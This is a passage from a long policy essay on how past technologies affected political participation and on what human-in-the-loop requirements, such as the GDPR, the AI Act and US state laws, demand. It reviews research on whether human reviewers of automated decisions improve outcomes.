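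Some of what people learned through mobile internet was true. When corruption was revealed by events such as the Panama Papers, a large leak of documents about offshore companies, people in regions with 3G came to see their government as more corrupt. In the few countries with the least corruption, Guriev and colleagues found that mobile internet raised approval of the government. A fall in trust is therefore a poor measure of damage to democracy, since citizens who stop trusting a corrupt government have become better informed.

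As mobile internet spread in Europe, governing parties lost votes and populist opposition parties gained them, while other opposition parties neither gained nor lost. Voters used what they learned to punish their governments, but they did so by choosing parties that are often hostile to courts and other limits on power.

The result on censorship is also relevant to Duvenaud's worry that governments will allow citizens only "hobbled" AI advisers. Governments could censor without banning mobile phones. People under censorship could still get 3G and use it for most things, but their opinion of the government didn't change.

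### What hundreds of studies of digital media add

Each of these studies covers a particular place, and a review can show how typical they are. Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues collected 496 articles linking digital media to political outcomes in *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (2023). Using digital media was associated with participating more in politics and consuming more information, often in autocracies and new democracies. It was also associated with lower political trust, more populism and more polarisation, and these were more pronounced in established democracies.

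The difference between kinds of country seems plausible. Where the state controls the newspapers, the internet may be the first source of independent news, but in an old democracy it competes with a press that was already free. Most of the articles report correlations, though, and people who are already angry with the government may spend more time reading about it online. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues therefore also looked separately at the small group of studies with causal evidence.

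Xia, Ye and Debnath (2025), in *A Comment on "A Systematic Review of Worldwide Causal and Correlational Evidence"*, repeated the review and extended it to March 2024. They screened 2,567 papers, added the 110 that met the original criteria, and found a few minor coding errors that didn't affect the main results. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's announcement, *The evidence is piling up*, calls digital media a threat to democracy in its headline, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Repeating a review can confirm that it summarised its studies accurately, but it can't turn correlations into causes, and the 110 added papers help only to the extent that their methods are better. Lisa Oswald, who co-wrote the original review, says in the same announcement that researchers still urgently need to find out "What causes what?"

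### How a voting machine changed Brazil's health budgets

Newspapers, broadcasting and the internet changed whether people voted or what they thought. Electronic voting in Brazil changed whether the votes of people who already went to the polls had any effect. In *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, Fujiwara (2015) traced the consequences through to babies' birth weight.

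In the early 1990s, 23% of Brazilian adults could not read or write a simple note. They had the right to vote, and the law fined those between 18 and 70 who failed to, but to vote for the state legislature they had to write a candidate's name or a five-digit number on a paper ballot. Printing a list of names would have been impractical, because there could be so many candidates. In the state of São Paulo in 1998, 1,265 people ran for the state legislature, and voters had to vote in four other contests on the same day. Officials discarded any ballot that was blank or that they could not match to a candidate or party. In 1994, when Brazil used only paper ballots, they discarded about a third of the votes for state legislatures in the average municipality.

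The electoral authority then introduced a machine with a small screen and a keypad like a telephone's. The voter typed a number, saw the candidate's name, party and photograph, and either confirmed the choice or started again. If no candidate had that number, a warning appeared. The machine also showed the contests one at a time, so voters could no longer write a choice on the wrong ballot. The authority mainly wanted to count votes faster and more cheaply, and the machine's chief designer later called the drop in wasted votes "a surprise".

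In 1998 the authority did not have enough machines for the whole country, so it gave them to municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters. Nearly all the smaller ones kept paper. A town with 41,000 voters is much like one with 40,000, so any sudden difference between towns just above and just below the cutoff probably came from the machines. Economists call this kind of comparison a regression discontinuity design. The authority announced the cutoff in May 1998 but used registration figures from 1996, so towns could not adjust their numbers to get the machines.

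Just below the cutoff, about 78% of the votes cast for state legislatures were valid, and the machines raised this by about 12 percentage points. Turnout didn't change. The gain was 15 to 18 points in towns with above-average illiteracy and 9 to 11 in the others, which suggests that the machines mostly helped people who had struggled with writing. Fujiwara found no such jump at the same cutoff in 1994, when every town used paper, or in 2002, when every town used machines.

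Left-wing parties also gained somewhat, moving the average vote 0.22 points to the left on a ten-point scale. This result is weaker, because the estimate shrinks and loses precision when Fujiwara compares only towns very close to the cutoff.

The machines may also have changed the opportunities for cheating. *Free or fair elections?*, another analysis of their introduction, finds that they stopped officials from adding votes to the tally sheets after the polls closed, but made it relatively more attractive to have people vote more than once. Multiple voting can't explain much of the 12-point gain, because it would have raised recorded turnout, and turnout was the same on both sides of the cutoff in 1998.

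The new votes mattered for health because poorer Brazilians depended on the free public health service. Only about a quarter of the population, mostly the better off, had access to private care. State governments paid for nearly 30% of the public service, and state legislators could ask for more money for clinics or family doctors in the places that had voted for them. The new votes gave legislators who wanted to be re-elected a stronger reason to ask for that money.

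Each state has a single budget, so Fujiwara had to compare states to see whether the budgets changed. S is the share of a state's voters who lived in municipalities above the cutoff. These voters switched to machines between the 1994 and 1998 elections, and the rest switched between 1998 and 2002. If the new votes drove health spending, a state with S = 0.8, where most voters switched early, should have seen it grow faster than a state with S = 0.2 after 1998, and slower after 2002.

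That is what happened. Comparing a state where everyone lived above the cutoff with one where nobody did, health's share of the budget grew by 3.9 percentage points more in the first period and by 2.9 points less in the second. Both figures estimate the same effect with opposite signs, so Fujiwara combined them:

(3.9 − (−2.9)) / 2 = 3.4 percentage points.

The full switch to electronic voting raised health's share of state budgets by 3.4 percentage points over eight years, an increase of about a third. Total spending didn't detectably change. The extra money seems to have come from the "administration and planning" category, where states may have cut either waste or useful projects.

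Among mothers who had not finished primary school, the share with at least seven prenatal visits also rose by about 7 percentage points, and the share of their babies born weighing under 2.5 kilograms fell by about 0.5 points, from an average of 7.7%. Fujiwara found no significant change in either figure for mothers with more schooling.

An unrelated event could explain these results only if it had favoured the states with many large towns after one election and the other states after the next. It would also have had to affect less educated mothers but not the rest, and state health budgets but not municipal ones. This is hard to imagine, although with only 27 states some of the estimates are rough. The estimate for prenatal visits falls by about half when Fujiwara leaves out four states that used machines everywhere in 1998, but the budget result is much firmer. He also warns that the effects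 may be smaller in countries with simpler ballots, and that losses elsewhere in the budget could offset some of the gain in health.

Brazil's voting machines gave millions of people who had been voting for years some influence on what their state government did, because the authorities could now count their votes. Nobody's legal rights had changed. The reverse could also happen. If an office replaced its paper forms with a system that some people couldn't use, those people would lose influence but keep their rights, and the system's designers might be as surprised by the effect as Brazil's were.

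### What this history can say about AI

The effect of each technology on participation depended on what it carried and what people could do with it, given existing parties, courts and election officials. Spanish-language television news and television in general had opposite effects, and mobile internet did not change government approval where the internet was censored. We therefore can't predict AI's effect just by asking which of these technologies it most resembles.

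The Italian reversal offers some hope that societies adapt, but it took most of a decade, and it happened because a group of outsiders wanted the votes of people who had stopped voting. Other losses lasted longer. By the usual estimates, American presidential turnout did not return to its 1960 level until 2020, and by then too much else had changed to credit the recovery to a change in television. If AI changes politics faster than broadband did, and adapting again takes ten years, most of the important decisions could be made in that time.

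AI also differs from these technologies because it can write news, petitions and official replies. A telephone network helped Italians organise, but every message on it came from a person. With AI, measures of participation could rise while fewer people took part, and an official reading the messages might not be able to tell.

The more serious limit of these studies is that leverage stayed roughly constant while explicit control grew or shrank. A governor in the 1930s who sent relief to a county with many radios expected its voters to help keep him in office. Both he and the Brazilian legislators who funded clinics governed people whose work and taxes the state needed. The studies' results would be much the same whether voting can work without leverage or depends on it completely.

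Electronic voting in Brazil shows that votes can give people influence they do not already have for other reasons. The state's need for poor Brazilians' labour did not jump when a town passed 40,500 voters, or track the delivery of voting machines across the states. Only the number of votes that counted changed, and health budgets changed as a result. But legislators responded because voters could remove them from office, and because they expected the courts, the civil service and the police to enforce the result. Those institutions were staffed by people who would also have to live under the next government.

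## What a human-in-the-loop requirement demands

Courts, tax offices and police forces employ people partly because they can't run without them. A human-in-the-loop law could keep some of those people in place even once software could do their work. How much human influence the law preserved would depend on what it required them to do, since "human in the loop" can describe a judge who hears a whole case or a clerk who clicks a button.

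### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, the system cannot carry out a decision until a person acts. In a county benefits office, for example, no refusal letter would go out until a caseworker had approved it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The letters would go out automatically, but a supervisor could stop one that looked wrong. With humans out of the loop, nobody reviews individual decisions or can step in before they take effect.

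Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, count anyone who can intervene in an individual decision as in the loop, which would include the supervisor. That suits their survey of existing law, but it obscures a difference that matters for disempowerment. If every caseworker and supervisor went on strike, an office with humans in the loop would stop sending letters, while one with humans on the loop could keep sending them.

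Institutional oversight is control over whether and how an organisation uses a system, as opposed to review of individual outputs. Arthur Sidney, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, argues in FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* that an agency can satisfy a human-in-the-loop rule with a reviewer who lacks the information, time or support to challenge the system. He thinks someone must also have the power to suspend the system and be responsible when it fails. A county could have institutional oversight without a human in the loop if software settled every claim, auditors checked a sample each month and a board could cancel the contract.

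The definitions are harder to apply to a clerk who approves 300 recommendations an hour. She has twelve seconds for each, but she is in the loop because nothing takes effect until she clicks. Some scholars would exclude her because her part isn't meaningful. Crootof and colleagues deliberately include people like her, because laws often give people this role without making sure they can do it. That seems the better choice, because if only effective reviewers counted, a human in the loop would be a successful safeguard by definition.

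*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes more exactly what the person in the loop can do. It borrows the idea of an oracle machine from the theory of computation. The software runs by itself except at certain points, where it passes a question to a person and continues with the answer. The paper models the person as a function that turns questions into answers. A question is a "real query" if the answer can change which results are still possible, not counting the option of stopping the machine without a result.

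If the software puts no real queries to the person, she is only monitoring. If it puts exactly one, and her answer is the final result, she acts at the endpoint. If it puts more, they work out the result together. A route planner, for example, could offer a driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or ask her while planning when she wants to travel and how often she wants to stop. In principle, a designer could replace twenty yes-or-no questions with a single choice from a list of 2²⁰ (about a million) routes, but nobody could read a list that long.

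The clerk is monitoring if she can only approve a recommendation or halt the process, but she has one real query per file if she can grant a claim that the software recommended refusing. The theory describes what her answer could change, but twelve seconds is hardly enough time to reach a different answer from the software's, and people tend to defer to software even when they have longer.

An appeal can bring a person in too late. Suppose software stops a man's benefit in March and a tribunal restores it in June. Nobody was in the loop when the payments stopped. However carefully the tribunal judges his case, he has gone three months without the money, and people who don't appeal never reach a tribunal. If the law kept the payments going until the hearing, a person would be in the loop, but only for claimants who appealed.

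A manager who sets the rules but sees no cases is out of the loop, even though she chooses the score at which the software refuses a claim and so influences more claimants than any caseworker does. Chiodo and colleagues use the term "human in command" for a person who determines how a system works at a high level. The manager can correct a mistake that affects thousands of people, but she won't notice that one man's medical form left out his bad weeks.

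### Reasons for keeping a person

Crootof and colleagues describe nine roles that a person in the loop might have, and complain that lawmakers rarely specify which they want. They think lawmakers too often assume that a person and a machine together will have the strengths of both. For example, if a car drives well on motorways but badly around debris, a driver might be expected to take over when debris appears, but the handover can come too late. American regulators found sixteen crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had given up control less than one second before impact, leaving the driver too little time to do much.

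The most familiar role for a human in the loop is correcting errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud and, if they didn't answer a questionnaire, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong. Where a person had reviewed the case, 44% were wrong. The comparison is rough because the reviewed cases may have differed from the others, and 44% is still far too high. A rule meant to catch errors has to give the reviewer the power to change the result, enough time, and evidence beyond the system's recommendation.

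A caseworker who sees one file at a time can't tell whether the software refuses more claims from one ethnic group than from another. To correct such bias, somebody has to compare thousands of decisions, which is a job for institutional oversight.

A person who must take over when the system fails needs warning and regular practice. American railway rules require designers of automatic braking systems to keep the train's operator "in the loop" for at least thirty minutes at a time and to prevent her from losing track of what is happening.

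Someone whose role is to explain a decision has to understand how the software reached it, but doesn't need the power to change it. Without that understanding, they can only make up a plausible reason.

A rule about respect for the person affected is harder to write, because people disagree about what respect requires. One view is that letting a machine settle a serious matter in someone's life is degrading, however accurate the machine is. A law based on this view must reserve the decision for a person. A more modest view is that the person affected needs a chance to explain their circumstances and contest the result. A law could guarantee that without specifying whether a person or a machine drafts the decision.

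If the person is there to bear responsibility, she needs authority, information and time. Otherwise she will take the blame for choices other people made. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples to protect the driver, but here the person protects the technology by taking the blame. A fair rule would also assign responsibility to the people who designed the system or decided to buy it.

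If a human-in-the-loop requirement is meant to slow a system down, a fast reviewer makes it less effective. Requiring a person to approve every trade would remove much of the advantage of high-frequency trading, whether or not she understood the trades. A law meant to protect jobs can set a minimum number of staff, though keeping truck drivers in work after automated trucks had become safer might lead to more road deaths. A person who helps the public use a system may need no power over its decisions. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many people are put in the loop merely to show that somebody has done something about the risk.

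The disempowerment argument adds a tenth reason, which is that a law can keep an institution dependent on people. If every refusal requires a trained caseworker, the county has to recruit and keep caseworkers and consider whether they would carry out a policy they thought cruel. A rule that only human police officers may make arrests would work the same way, with much more at stake.

Protecting jobs would not be enough to give people leverage, because clerks whose only task was to click would be as easy to replace as the Gulf states' migrant workers. The law would also have to require skills that take time to acquire and protect staff who refuse an order they think unlawful. Staff would need to decide some cases without the software so that they remained able to do the work.

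This leverage would be less secure than the leverage taxpayers have over a government that needs their money, because a legislature can repeal a staffing rule whenever it has the votes. It would also belong to the caseworkers, who might not use it for the claimants, and if the software made better decisions, keeping people involved would leave claimants worse off. An advantage of the rule is that repealing it would be a public act that opponents could see and fight, whereas an office can quietly stop replacing its staff without any vote.

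### What European law requires

The main European provisions and a recent Californian bill differ on nearly every practical point.

| Provision | Who must act | When | With what power | On what information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Someone at the organisation that made the decision | When the affected person asks | To intervene, after hearing the person's view | Article 22 doesn't specify |
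| AI Act, Article 14 | People the organisation assigns to oversee the system | While the system is in use | To override its output or stop it | Enough to interpret the output and know the system's limits |
| AI Act, rule for remote biometric identification | At least two trained people | Before anyone acts on a match | To confirm the match or not | Each must check it separately |
| California bill SB 947 | The employer's reviewer | Before a hiring, firing or promotion decision | To decide, with AI only assisting | Evidence the reviewer has gathered independently |

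The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly agreed. People then still have the right to human intervention, to give their view and to contest the decision. The human intervention might come only after the decision has taken effect, and only for those who ask for it.

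In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it harder for an organisation to exploit the word "solely" by having a clerk hurriedly approve a result and then claiming that a person had decided. A woman had been refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but, citing trade secrecy, refused to disclose how it weighted the information behind it. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions. But clients generally can't explain a score, because they don't have the necessary information.

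The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. It also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a site about constitutional law, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a finding of fact. The same score might therefore be a decision at a bank that nearly always follows it and only advice at one that often departs from it. On this reasoning, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 just by adding a person to the process. It is less clear how far the ruling reaches. SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, and the court was partly worried that customers would lose legal protection because the work was split between them. A court might treat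 a clerk and software in the same office differently, even if the clerk followed the software just as closely.

Article 22 may also change, as the European Commission has proposed amending it in the Digital Omnibus, a package of legal changes. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text among member states appeared to drop the change. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU announced the member states' agreed position on the wider data-protection changes (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, negotiations will begin once the European Parliament agrees its own position. The present wording applies until the two sides adopt a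 new one.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it, which would probably include many decisions that clerks approve in a hurry. But the Act also permits solely automated decisions more widely than before, as long as people can obtain human intervention and contest the result.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" uses of AI, which include many decisions about public benefits, jobs and credit. The system's maker must design it so that people can understand its limits, override it, stop it and remain aware of the danger of trusting it too much. The organisation that uses it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A human on the loop could meet these requirements, because for most of these uses nobody has to act before a decision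 takes effect. The stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, does put people in the loop, although EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities.

Article 14 specifies much more fully than Article 22 what the overseer must know and be able to do. Its weakness is that it uses the methods of product safety to protect fundamental rights as well as health. Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft for this combination, and the final Act kept it. A stop button, which helps when a machine is about to hurt someone, does little for a claimant who wants a person to listen to him.

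These duties do not yet apply. Most were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through another part of the Digital Omnibus. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that member states' representatives confirmed a compromise on 13 May 2026, and Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* dates its adoption to 29 June. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as benefits and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. A European benefits office therefore has sixteen more months in which it could install a system and lay off its experienced staff before Article 14 applies.

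### American state laws

US states have passed or considered many narrower laws, most covering a single sector. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, finds that the weakest require little more than a person's presence. A 2025 Virginia law bars AI from making critical criminal-justice decisions without "human involvement". Under some other bills, a company need not disclose that it used AI if a person has reviewed the document, so a quick glance could be enough to avoid disclosure. A Washington law passed in 2026 is more specific, requiring a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit.

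Unions and professional associations have often supported bills that give the reviewer more power. The proposed federal Right to Override Act would let healthcare workers reject a system's output when they judged that best for the patient. A California bill, AB 2575, would protect healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm. Another, SB 1011, would give workers in critical infrastructure "unimpeded authority" to override a model. An earlier version of SB 1011 would also have banned performance targets that might pressure workers into accepting the model's recommendations, and this ban would have done the most for a reviewer with only twelve seconds per file.

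In September 2026 California banned employers from leaving firing decisions to AI alone. Such a ban may change little if a manager can satisfy it by reading the AI's recommendation and agreeing. As Khan described it in August, when it was still a bill, SB 947 dealt with this by requiring the reviewer to compile separate evidence about the worker. A similar bill in Washington would stop schools from disciplining students on the basis of an algorithm's prediction unless a person had investigated independently. Gathering evidence takes time, so these rules would also make it harder for one manager to process hundreds of decisions.

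Other laws reserve particular work for people. Khan reports that in 2025 Texas prohibited using algorithms to deny healthcare benefits. A 2026 Illinois bill lists nursing tasks that AI may not perform, including assessments, triage and decisions to discharge a patient. Such laws come closest to preserving an institution's need for people, because a hospital could not legally do those tasks without nurses. They are probably also easier to enforce, since an inspector can find out who discharged a patient more easily than whether someone's review was meaningful. If software became much better than nurses at triage, though, patients would get worse triage because of the restriction.

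### Weapons and "meaningful human control"

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where Article 36, a British campaign group, began using it in 2013. Campaigners wanted a standard that would rule out an operator who fires whenever a prompt appears on his screen. Such an operator is in the loop, but he hasn't judged whether the target is lawful.

There is no agreement on exactly what the standard requires. Chiodo and colleagues cite four conditions that Sterz and colleagues proposed for effective oversight of AI in general. The overseer must understand the system adequately and have the self-control to act on her own judgment, the power to intervene effectively, and intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight. A soldier under fire could easily fail to meet the first two. The need for human control also varies with the target. Crootof and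 colleagues note that an incoming missile has no dignity to respect, so dignity is not a reason to have a person choose each target in missile defence.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, under a treaty that restricts certain conventional weapons. The UN secretary-general called for a binding agreement by 2026, and the treaty's expert group was due to report to a review conference in November of that year. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. Wording has been one obstacle. The United States has long preferred the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not rule out a weapon that selects its own targets after a commander has decided to launch it.

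## Whether human reviewers change the outcome

Laws that require human review assume that the reviewer will sometimes change the decision, usually for the better. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals that rely on this assumption, and concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies require. Twenty of the documents restricted decisions made "solely" by software, fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. None of the seven defined "meaningful" precisely, but reviewers generally had to be able to reject a recommendation, understand the system and weigh the other evidence.

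Green argues that research gives little reason to expect human review to work. Judges in several parts of the United States were free to reject the recommendations of risk-assessment software and often did, but frequently to detain people it had recommended releasing. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explaining how software reached its answer can make people trust it more even when the answer is wrong, and training reduces over-reliance without eliminating it. Green thinks the underlying problem is that agencies buy software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.

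Green also argues that human-in-the-loop rules make bad systems look acceptable. Detroit's police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, and the companies behind the system also blamed its users. Yet the chief has admitted that the system is wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the detectives' involvement drew attention away from the people who had chosen to use such a system.

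Green's other main example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so it has no use if it isn't allowed to change any.

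Much of the research Green cites concerned software far simpler than today's. He also mentions an exception, a child-welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of their tool's errors. Whether review helps seems to depend on how many wrong recommendations reviewers catch and how many right ones they overturn, which a law can't determine just by requiring a reviewer.

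### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation and discount evidence against it. A caseworker might approve a refusal even though the medical form in front of her supports the claim, or miss a problem because the software raised no alert. The EU's AI Act names the bias, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the bias persists with new AI tools, although its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

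One of the experiments behind that assessment is a randomised trial with 2,784 participants by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*. American online workers used tables from company reports to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand to control which were wrong. Some participants could reject a figure with a click, while others also had to enter the right one.

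Participants who had to enter the right figure rejected fewer suggestions and so let more errors through. The Safety Report reasonably cites this as a sign that people take mental shortcuts. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. That difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues accounted for participants' other characteristics, but the extra work still didn't make the results worse.

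Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules to spot. Better software will probably misspell or invent fewer figures, so a larger share of the remaining errors will be the kind reviewers are worst at catching.

People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than its admirers and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. A bonus for the best performers made no real difference, but it was only 75 pence and only the top tenth could win it.

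The trial probably overstates how often reviewers would catch errors in an office. The researchers scored each participant on seven figures, four of which were wrong. A caseworker who sees one error in twenty files has much less reason to stay alert, and people searching for something tend to miss it more often when it is rare.

Who the reviewers are also matters. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gave wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks to cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and to members of the public. The estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public. The gap may be due to training or to how West Point selects its students.

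Expertise seems to help in other settings too. In the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while the four that found no bias all used experts on tasks that suited their expertise. When studies of experts doing realistic work did find the bias, it was much weaker. Experienced caseworkers may therefore do better than the online experiments imply, at least if they have time to use their expertise.

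### Rejecting good advice

Professionals can also trust software too little. In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan, as Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

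About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told those with an AI which kind they had.

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the system graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Those with an AI earned no more than those without one.

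The discriminatory system still affected the results. Professionals choosing alone favoured women, while those with the generic system favoured men. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own account of the study, concludes that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The participants seem to have ignored much of the useful advice but adopted some of the prejudice.

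The software was a simple statistical model, so the study provides little evidence of how professionals would treat a current AI system that could argue for its recommendation. The findings from the follow-up interviews may be more relevant to current systems. Participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software. If an employer chooses both the software and the reviewer, the reviewer may therefore offer little resistance, even if she has the legal right to overrule the software.

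### When review makes decisions worse

Suppose the county benefits office makes 100,000 decisions a year with software that gets 5% of them wrong. Reviewers look at every file, catch 20% of the errors, and overturn 1% of the correct decisions.

The reviewers fix 1,000 of the 5,000 wrong decisions, but they also make 950 of the 95,000 correct ones wrong. This leaves the office with 4,950 errors, only 50 fewer than before. At five minutes a file, reviewing all 100,000 decisions takes more than 8,000 hours.

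If e is the share of decisions the software gets wrong, c the share of errors that reviewers catch and w the share of correct decisions that they wrongly overturn, review improves accuracy only if

c × e > w × (1 − e).

The left side is the share of all decisions that reviewers fix, here 1%, and the right side is the share they wrongly overturn, here 0.95%. The wrongful-overturn rate matters so much because correct decisions outnumber wrong ones nineteen to one. The table keeps the reviewers the same and changes only the software.

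| Decisions the software gets wrong | Errors fixed | Correct decisions spoiled | Net gain | Catch rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4,000 | 800 | 3,200 | 4% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 19% |
| 2% | 400 | 980 | −580 | 49% |
| 1% | 200 | 990 | −790 | 99% |

Even poor reviewers are useful when the software is wrong 20% of the time. When it is wrong 1% of the time, they would have to catch practically every error to make up for the correct decisions they overturn. If the error rate is lower than that, even catching every error would not be enough.

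Real reviewers would change as the software improved. They would probably catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, because these would be harder to see. They might also come to trust the software and overturn fewer of its decisions, both right and wrong, so review would do less harm but also little good. Either way, the argument that reviewing every decision improves accuracy gets weaker.

Some errors do more harm than others. If fixing a wrongful refusal matters more than avoiding a wrongful grant, the office can multiply each side of the rule by how much is at stake. With software that is wrong 1% of the time, the reviewers in the table would still be worth having if each error they fixed mattered at least five times as much as each correct decision they spoiled, which might well be true when the decision concerns a disabled man's only income.

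The other reasons for keeping a person, such as respect for the claimant, clear responsibility and the office's dependence on its staff, don't weaken as the software improves. Accuracy figures can even hide these reasons, because an auditor who takes the software's strict reading of a rule as correct will count a caseworker's generous reading as a mistake. Not all such discretion is welcome, as the American judges show, but an office that judged its reviewers only by accuracy would train them to stop using discretion at all.

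### What override rates leave out

Public agencies often cite the number of times staff have overruled a system as evidence that people are still in charge. Override rates vary widely. In the 2010s, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into groups that determined what help they could get, and clerks changed the result in fewer than one in a hundred cases. American judges have departed from risk assessments far more often.

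A low overturn rate might mean that clerks are afraid to disagree or that the software is usually right. In the county's example, reviewers overturn 1,950 decisions, or about 2%, and almost half of those changes are mistakes. A perfect reviewer would overturn the 5% of decisions that are wrong. A reviewer who overturned 5% at random would have the same rate, but would fix only 250 errors and reverse 4,750 correct decisions.

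British and European data-protection authorities have warned in guidance that a system's decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with it too often. An office could get around this by telling staff to disagree more often, without making them any better at judging when they should.

Offices can also make it harder for reviewers to disagree with a tool's recommendation. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studies Avola, a tool that a Dutch city uses to help decide who is eligible for welfare. The city says that caseworkers always make the final decision. But in a workshop, someone from a civil society organisation suggested that caseworkers may be short of time and may have to justify any departure from Avola's recommendation in a report, which quality-assurance staff would then check.

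That was an outsider's remark in a study with eight participants, so it doesn't show how often caseworkers give way. But such rules do exist elsewhere. Green notes that Allegheny County has required written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides.

If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a report, caseworkers will probably disagree less. In the trial by Beck and colleagues, even having to type a corrected figure reduced disagreement. Fewer overrides aren't always bad for accuracy, because staff may drop more mistaken objections than good ones, but they do reduce caseworkers' influence. A manager who wanted to reduce that influence could require reports for disagreements and present this as quality control. An office could make the burden more equal by also asking for reasons in a random sample of approvals.

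The Dutch city could not have worked out whether Avola's reviewers were improving its decisions. Its fundamental-rights assessment included a question about how it measured errors. The answer was that "it happens", but was "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". Without a record of errors, nobody can calculate how often reviewers catch them or how often reviewers wrongly overturn a correct result.

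### When people know something the software doesn't

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides the best evidence that people and software can do well together. It reports a randomised trial at a child-protection service in Colorado, which covered 4,681 children from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers decided which reported families to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 that estimated each child's risk of being taken into foster care. The workers were free to ignore the score.

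Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about the same share of families in both groups. A broader index of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a modest change that was only just statistically significant. Still, hospital records are a much better test than whether workers agreed with the software.

The teams didn't choose which children to investigate by score alone. The software used past records but could not use the new allegation, which the workers had also heard. A family with a long history might get a high score even when the latest report didn't describe abuse. Another might have no history but face a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which the law required the service to investigate. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score helped workers concentrate on what had recently changed in a family.

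This trial compared social workers who had the software with social workers who didn't, but justifying a human-in-the-loop law requires showing that software with a person does better than software alone. Having the algorithm alone judge a group of families would have been illegal and impractical. Grimon and Mills estimate that the algorithm alone would probably have done worse, but this estimate relies on modelling rather than the random assignment. The workers' advantage may also not last, because a current AI system could read a transcript of the call.

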